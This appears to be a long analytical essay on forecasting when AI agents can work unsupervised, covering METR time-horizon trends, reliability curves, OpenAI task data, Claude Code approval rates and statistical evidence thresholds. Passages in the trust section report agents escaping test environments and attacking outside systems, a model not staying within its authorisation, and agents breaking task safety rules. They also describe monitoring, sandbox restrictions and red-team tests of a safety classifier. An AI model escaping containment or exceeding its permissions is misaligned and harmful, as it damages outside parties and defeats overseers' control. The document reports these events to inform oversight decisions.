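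The measured rate of improvement also depends on the tasks used. When METR switched to a new task suite, its time-horizon estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimate and raising the later one made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 even though the models had not changed. METR considers the new suite better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

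When a trend is fitted to only the latest data, one unusually good release near the end can change the slope a lot. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024, and 210 days historically. These figures look like a steady acceleration, but each of the shorter periods contains only a handful of record-setting models.

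### What the new task suite can measure

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the January suite to measure well. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones. Lee reports a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. METR now leaves out of its fit any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. Above that length, the old suite can show only that a model is very good.

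METR published a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026, with results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite has much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continues on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites figures from The Information showing that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

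Both published numbers are second-hand and rounded, so "about a week" is best read as roughly 40 hours. The evidence on how long tasks take people is also getting weaker as the tasks get longer. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. At the $120 an hour that the billing company pays its reviewers, timing three engineers on a one-month task would cost about $60,000, and some of them might fail the task.

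The November figures allow a rough test of the January ones. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, the three doubling times in the right-hand column imply horizons of about 16, 27 and 57 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The reported figure of about 40 hours falls between the two higher predictions. The comparison is loose because the suite changed, but a prediction based on the trend since 2019 would have been too low by a factor of about two and a half after ten months.

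### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the time until the horizon reaches some target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current).

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until the middle of 2028. At 7 months per doubling, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

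The 40 hours could easily be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even when only a few people attempted the task or some of them failed. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon goes up by the same factor, and the slope of the line stays the same.

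The table applies that factor of 2.3 to the starting point and gives the months from November 2026 until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting at 17 hours | Starting at 40 hours | Starting at 92 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 4.3 months | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| 7 months | 48 | 40 | 31 |

Moving from the middle column to either side shifts the forecast by four or five months in the top row and by about eight in the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the bottom shifts it by 15 to 23 months. The starting horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40 to shift the 3.6-month forecast as much as switching to the 7-month trend does. So for forecasting dates, whether a new model's horizon is 12 hours or 16 matters less than how fast horizons are growing.

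The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a twelfth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.6 doublings. Requiring 80% success on year-long tasks therefore adds about 13 months to the faster forecast and 25 to the slower one, assuming the gap stays the same size.

Published extrapolations often come with uncertainty bands, which can make them look more reliable than they are. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend to estimate when it will reach a working day, week, month and year, and resamples the set of models 10,000 times to see how much those dates vary. The resulting bands reflect only variation among the models, not uncertainty about the tasks. They also depend on the trend continuing, which is the main uncertainty for most readers.

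### A second measure, and a test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress by combining results from many benchmarks (37 by Todd's count in spring 2026) into one score for each model. Results from models that have taken both an easy test and a harder one show how much harder the second is, so a chain of overlapping tests makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. The scale's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, scores 150.

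*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 ECI points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

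One company's progress can differ from progress at the frontier. Todd noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index (AECI), while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's index. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so part of the jump may have been the company catching up. Todd also pointed out that a single model should barely change estimates of a trend.

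To test whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the models that came later, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It preferred the curve with the smallest errors over the following six months. This is a better test than choosing the curve that fits all the data most closely, since a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

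Epoch ran the comparison on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

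WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is not much for detecting a change in the rate of improvement.

Epoch could not settle on a growth rate because several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. Over six months, a trend that changed speed once, in 2024, is hard to distinguish from one that keeps speeding up, but the two would give very different ten-year forecasts.

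### From the trend to a forecast

To predict from these measurements when AI will be largely unsupervised, a forecaster has to believe that they track the work that matters, that the trend has a cause that will persist, and that this level of autonomy lies on the same scale.

Predicting from past rates of improvement assumes that the measure tracks what matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR has acknowledged that its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require saving resources, and seldom punish mistakes. Real work looks harder for AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon closer to three hours than to forty. Naam estimates that, at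 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times longer than those on Google's.

A constant gap delays the date without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which adds only 18 months at the faster rate. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, in which case real-world horizons double more slowly than METR's. The measured slope could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

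Past data support this premise fairly well for self-contained software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, finds that the time these tasks take humans is a good guide overall to how hard they are for AI, although the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. There is much less evidence for work on systems like billing software with eight years of undocumented exceptions.

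A straight line through past points doesn't explain what causes the trend. METR's original fit had an R² of 0.98, meaning that release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* disputes that this is strong evidence for exponential growth. An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it starts to level off.

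The reply is that companies have been greatly increasing the inputs that should produce such a trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. The use of AI in research may be a third, more recent cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

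Computing power and algorithms seem very likely to drive the trend. How much each contributes is less certain, because both have improved quickly over the same years and rarely independently, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Past rates of improvement can predict future ones only if the causes persist, and computing power can't keep tripling every year far into the 2030s. If it stopped contributing to horizon growth and algorithms kept improving at their present rate, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 7.8, based on the estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to one of 2,000 would then take 44 months instead of 20. The slowdown could be greater, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. The gain from reasoning models might also have been a one-off, because new ways of training are easiest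 to scale up when companies have spent little on them.

However, the faster trend has lasted through 2025 and most of 2026, so forecasters who expected it to fade quickly have been wrong so far. Automated research might also replace some of the growth that chips stop providing. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of important constraints on Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times.

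Past data can only show how well extrapolation has worked over a given length of time, so they can't establish this premise. Epoch's main test used forecasts six months ahead, and the comparison with METR's January figures covers ten months. These results are decent evidence that the recent trend will hold through most of 2027, but weak evidence that it will still hold in 2031.

Extrapolating from past improvement assumes that a year-long project is much like a longer version of a week-long one, which may not be true. Todd reports that many people accept this assumption because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. For the same reason, they expect the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, to grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on his post disagrees, arguing that a junior developer who can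 build a major feature with little help is not necessarily ready to guide a million-line project for years.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more general objection. Benchmarks can rank AI systems, but they have no unit like the degree Celsius for measuring how much better one system is than another, so claims about the speed of progress have no firm meaning. A ranking is enough to tell whether a system has passed a given threshold, but predicting the date by extending a straight line requires choosing a scale. Any scale on which past progress looks straight is a reasonable candidate, and two such scales can give very different forecasts for 2032.

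Review of ordinary billing changes stops paying for itself when fewer than 3.75% contain a fault. If an engineer would need half a day for each change, and success falls off with task length as it does for Opus 4.6, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours to reach that failure rate. That is five doublings from 40 hours, which would take 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. On these assumptions, the company could drop its routine checks by 2028 or 2029, well before the end of 2031, and this would affect how many reviewers the manager trains.

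For the code that moves money between bank accounts, review is worthwhile until the agent fails less than once in about 13,300 changes. By the same calculation, an agent that reliable would need a 50% horizon of 98 million hours, or 49,000 years of full-time work. This absurd result casts some doubt on the 1,300 hours too. METR fits its curve to tasks that models often fail, so the curve contains little information about failures that happen once in thousands of attempts. Agents may well become reliable enough to change payments code without human review, but a forecast of when would have to start from how often they fail at that job.

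## Why completing tasks is not the same as working unwatched

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours fails half of its week-long tasks. It can still be very useful to someone who reads every result and throws out the bad ones. But a company that puts the results into its billing system unchecked needs a more reliable agent, so it has to know how long a task the agent can complete 95% or 99% of the time. Nobody has measured that well, and reasonable estimates based on the 50% figure differ by a factor of more than fifty.

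### From 50% to 99%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested the simplest way to convert one success rate into another. He showed that METR's results roughly fit an agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. One way to picture this is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The 50% horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

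P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h).

If h is 40 hours, the agent completes 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks.

Under this model the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR has measured much wider gaps. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of nearly 11. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The 80% horizon soon rose sharply, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

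Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and it had changed little as models improved. (A possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an agent that is still on track after an hour is probably doing one of the easier ones.)

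For METR's human testers, k was about 0.37. If a person and an AI model had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore complete about 20% of tasks ten times that length, and the model about 6%. On very short tasks, the person would fail more often than the model.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. The last column is for the billing company, assuming that a change takes an engineer half a day. The company can stop reviewing ordinary changes once fewer than 3.75% of them contain a fault.

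| Curve | 80% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 40 hours | 99% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 40 hours | 50% horizon at which the company can drop review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 73 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 500 hours |
| METR's logistic curve, with the slope for Opus 4.6 | 3.3 hours | 38 seconds | 1,300 hours |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent's horizon grows from 40 hours to 73 in about three months and to 500 in 13, compared with the 18 months calculated earlier for 1,300. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton found that a logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. When both are fitted to the same data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. (The logistic row in the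 table is still the lowest, because Opus 4.6 has an unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.) Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" and that much useful work needs 99% reliability.

Running more tests on the existing tasks wouldn't fix this, because the tasks are not reliable enough. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because a description was confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring program made errors. A few broken tasks barely affect an estimate of the 50% point. But if one task in a hundred is broken, a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time. Even with flawless tasks, evaluators need a great many attempts to count rare failures.

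An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. ShellBench, a test of everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts, has each agent do every task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra had the best score of any model but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. An agent with a 79% chance of success on every run would succeed in all three about as often.

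ShellBench also includes safety requirements for its tasks, such as hiding a confidential token before passing on a document. About 10% of the attempts that got the right result still broke at least one of these requirements. Scoring only the results would have counted these attempts as successes. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40% of the time.

### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

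In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates differ more between kinds of work, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code, than they improved over those seven months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. By broader category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

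These figures come from everyday use, so unlike benchmark scores, they aren't based on a fixed set of tasks that every model attempted. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person, grouped the tasks by that estimate, and then estimated what share of each group the agents had completed on their own. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers learned what agents are good at and stopped delegating other tasks. It would understate the agents' improvement if researchers instead began delegating more ambitious tasks.

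It also matters whether the agent had human help. According to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes a day's work after a single correction saves its supervisor most of the day, but it fails without the supervisor.

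TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, p should include these failures that look like successes.

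### Naam's sixteen minutes

Naam used OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons gives roughly nine hours and six hours, hence the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps mentioned earlier. The forecast in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was more than a hundred times too high.

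Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasts, because a constant gap would only push the forecast dates back. He says that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend implies.

Part of the gap probably arises because the estimates assume different workers. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that METR expected an expert in the particular field to be up to ten times faster. An estimate of how long a job takes at OpenAI presumably assumes someone who already knows OpenAI's code. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap at OpenAI is only a factor of 3.3, or about six months of progress at METR's rate. This does more to defend METR's measurements than to help the billing company, which needs to compare the agent with its own engineers, who already know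 the code.

Some failures were also not really the agents' fault, because researchers sometimes gave them ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes broke. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. It's also unclear how many of these failures a company should discount. A researcher who plans to watch the agent doesn't need to write a precise request, so agents might do better with instructions written for unattended work. But people will keep writing vague requests, and an agent that works alone has to recognise them and ask for clarification.

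Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months, which is the best reply to the claim about growth. A rough calculation shows how this can fit with the slow growth Naam reports at 80% success. It assumes task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and uses the kind of curve METR uses, drawn through the two success rates for each month.

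| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to climb from 50% to 80%. (That the October figure equals Naam's is partly luck, since his includes the adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools.)

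These estimates rest on only four numbers, though, so they are imprecise. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled every four and a half months. If they had completed 11%, it would have shrunk. The same two changes put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 3.6 or 7 months. Naam used a monthly series, so his claim rests on more data than this table, but the series covers only a few months, and researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time. This evidence makes a growing gap at 80% plausible, but it is too weak to support a ten-year forecast.

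How many reviewers the manager should train depends heavily on which estimate is right. Going from 16-minute tasks to half-day tasks takes about four doublings. Agents would complete 80% of half-day tasks by the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes five months, but not until late 2032 if each takes 19 months. Even then, they would fail one task in five, which is more than five times the failure rate the company can accept on ordinary changes without review.

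### Work that no program can score

Lee points out that in real workplaces it sometimes isn't clear what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and people disagree at the end about whether the work was good. An engineer at the billing company might find an exception in the code that gives one customer a discount every March. It could be a bug or a promise that a salesperson made eight years ago, and she can't find out which by running an automatic test.

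METR included some work of this kind in its November evaluation, by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved even at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being one that METR's staff would want to use. Nobody can convert these ratings into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The Berkeley computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests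 and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

One reason to expect this weakness to last for a while is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has worked very well in coding and mathematics, where a program can run the code or check the answer within seconds. It works much less well when the score is slow to arrive or hard to define. For example, it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

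Companies can get around this by having people score the attempts, which is slow and expensive, or by having another AI model do it. But a model trained on an AI judge's scores learns to produce work that the judge rates highly. Training on scores from the lenient judges in the freelance test would reward attractive pictures of badly modelled buildings.

METR's main trend therefore gives little information about when agents can make judgment calls unsupervised. Skill at verifiable tasks may well carry over, since an agent that can investigate the billing code thoroughly will at least find the March discount and see that someone should ask about it. Experts interpreting these results disagree most about how far that skill carries over.

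### Ability without trust

In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper end of METR's scale, the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new autonomy record wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Events over the following months gave companies some good reasons to hesitate.

In July, OpenAI's agents left their controlled test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had taken over a German programmers' forum, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера, способного самостоятельно проводить исследования*. Anthropic's models had also left their test environments and attacked outside systems. The agents in these incidents were, if anything, too capable, since breaking into another organisation's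 computers takes skill, and a higher time horizon would have made it easier.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). It also isolated its riskiest work from the internet and tightened the limits on what agents could reach. irtafax reports that the monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, so monitoring all of it at that rate would cost $480 a day, which is much cheaper than having people read everything.

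Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Infobae reports that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November. Doubts about whether the model could be trusted had delayed a product by weeks, even though it was presumably good enough to sell.

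OpenAI has also started letting outsiders look for evidence that its agents can be trusted. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, none of which is about whether an agent can complete its tasks. The claims are that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

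Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders may therefore have to take some of the conclusions on trust.

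### Whether better agents need less supervision

The case for less supervision is that better agents make fewer mistakes, so p falls and each check is worth less. They may also ask for human input when it matters. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Claude asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones, and paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. An agent needs less watching if it asks about the March discount instead of deleting it.

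The case for more supervision is that L rises with ability. People give a better agent longer tasks and wider access, and it can do things with that access that a weaker one could not. Suppose the billing agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, so the company lets it work on far more systems, and the average failure now costs $40,000 instead of $2,000. If reviewers still catch 80% of failures, the value of reviewing a change rises from $32 to $64. A review costs $60, so the company should resume reviewing changes, even though it was right to stop when a review was worth only $32.

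A more capable agent's mistakes are likely to be harder to see, so the reviewers may no longer catch 80% of them. If q falls to 10%, review is worth only $8 and the company should drop it under the rule, even though the expected loss per change has doubled from $40 to $80. Such a review is a waste of money, but the company shouldn't just drop it and let the agent carry on as before. It needs to find a better check or give the agent less access.

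The two arguments apply to different kinds of supervision, so they conflict less than they seem to. People can reasonably read less of an agent's ordinary work as it gets better at that work. But limits on what it can access, and monitoring for attempts to get past those limits, should become stricter, at least until someone can show that the agent won't make such attempts. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern after July, tightening its controls while its researchers continued to delegate more.

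### What people do when an agent asks permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file, which is the step approval described at the start. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving.

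People also loosen their supervision as they gain experience. An Anthropic study from early 2026, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Instead of approving each action, they seem to have watched and stepped in when something looked wrong. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy people give them a "deployment overhang".

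TechRadar reports a lower rate of human oversight on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, than on simple ones (67% versus 87%). Under the rule, complex tasks should get more oversight if they fail more often and their failures do more harm. Perhaps complex tasks involve too many steps for anyone to approve each one, or perhaps the people who take them on are more experienced.

By August the approval rate was 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, which ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* describes in detail. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, one request displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did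 nothing harmful.)

The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than fifty requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier screens each action and blocks the dangerous ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6%.

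Paid testers working on someone else's project have less to lose than an engineer working on her own company's database, so real users may well be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people find it less tiresome. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce a difference like this even if both checks were equally good.

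The classifier misses things too. Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and even after Anthropic improved it, the classifier missed 7% of a set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Many users had stopped checking Claude Code's actions before Anthropic made auto mode the default. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those sessions, auto mode increases supervision. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for its Pro, Max and Team plans. By default, users on those plans moved from approving each action to reviewing exceptions, though they can still read the finished code before using it.

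So one form of supervision has already largely ended for many programmers, while agents were still failing at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Convenience was a major reason, and so was the discovery that a machine did this particular check better. A forecaster who assumes that people will keep checking until agents are 99% reliable will probably predict too late a date. The same users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They were evidently willing to read proposals about the direction of the work, which is also where METR found that models were weakest.

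## How much evidence it takes to remove the supervisor

An agent that makes one serious mistake in 20,000 changes is good enough to edit the billing company's payments code without review, because reviewing that code costs more than it saves once serious mistakes are rarer than about one in 13,300 changes. But nobody can show that the agent is good enough until the manager has seen it make tens of thousands of changes, because before then she can't tell it from a worse one.

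If the agent failed at some rate p, the chance of n clean changes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance drops to 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3, since ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n trials without a failure,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 changes takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the payments code needs 40,000.

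Most agents that are reliable enough to pass this test will fail it. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 has only a 14% chance of making 40,000 changes without a mistake. For an 80% chance, its failure rate would have to be about one in 179,000, which is 13 times better than the rate the test is meant to establish. An agent that makes one mistake can still qualify, but the number of changes required rises from 40,000 to about 63,000.

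A clean trial also counts only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that, for medicines, "no serious adverse effects were seen" means little until the reader knows how hard anyone looked. If the company's engineers catch 80% of faults, they need to read 50,000 clean changes instead of the original 40,000, and if they catch 10%, they need 400,000. At fifty changes a quarter, auditing even 40,000 would take 200 years.

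Ordinary billing changes need far less evidence, because the company can tolerate faults in 3.75% of them. Eighty changes without a fault would be enough, and a company that makes 10,000 a year produces that many in two working days. In practice some will have faults, so the manager would count them. If she finds eight in two weeks' worth of changes, or 400, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 3.6%, which is below the 3.75% limit.

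### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for driverless cars. They worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, and asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − 0.0000000109. For a confidence level C of 95%, the number of miles without a death is

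n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million.

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles.

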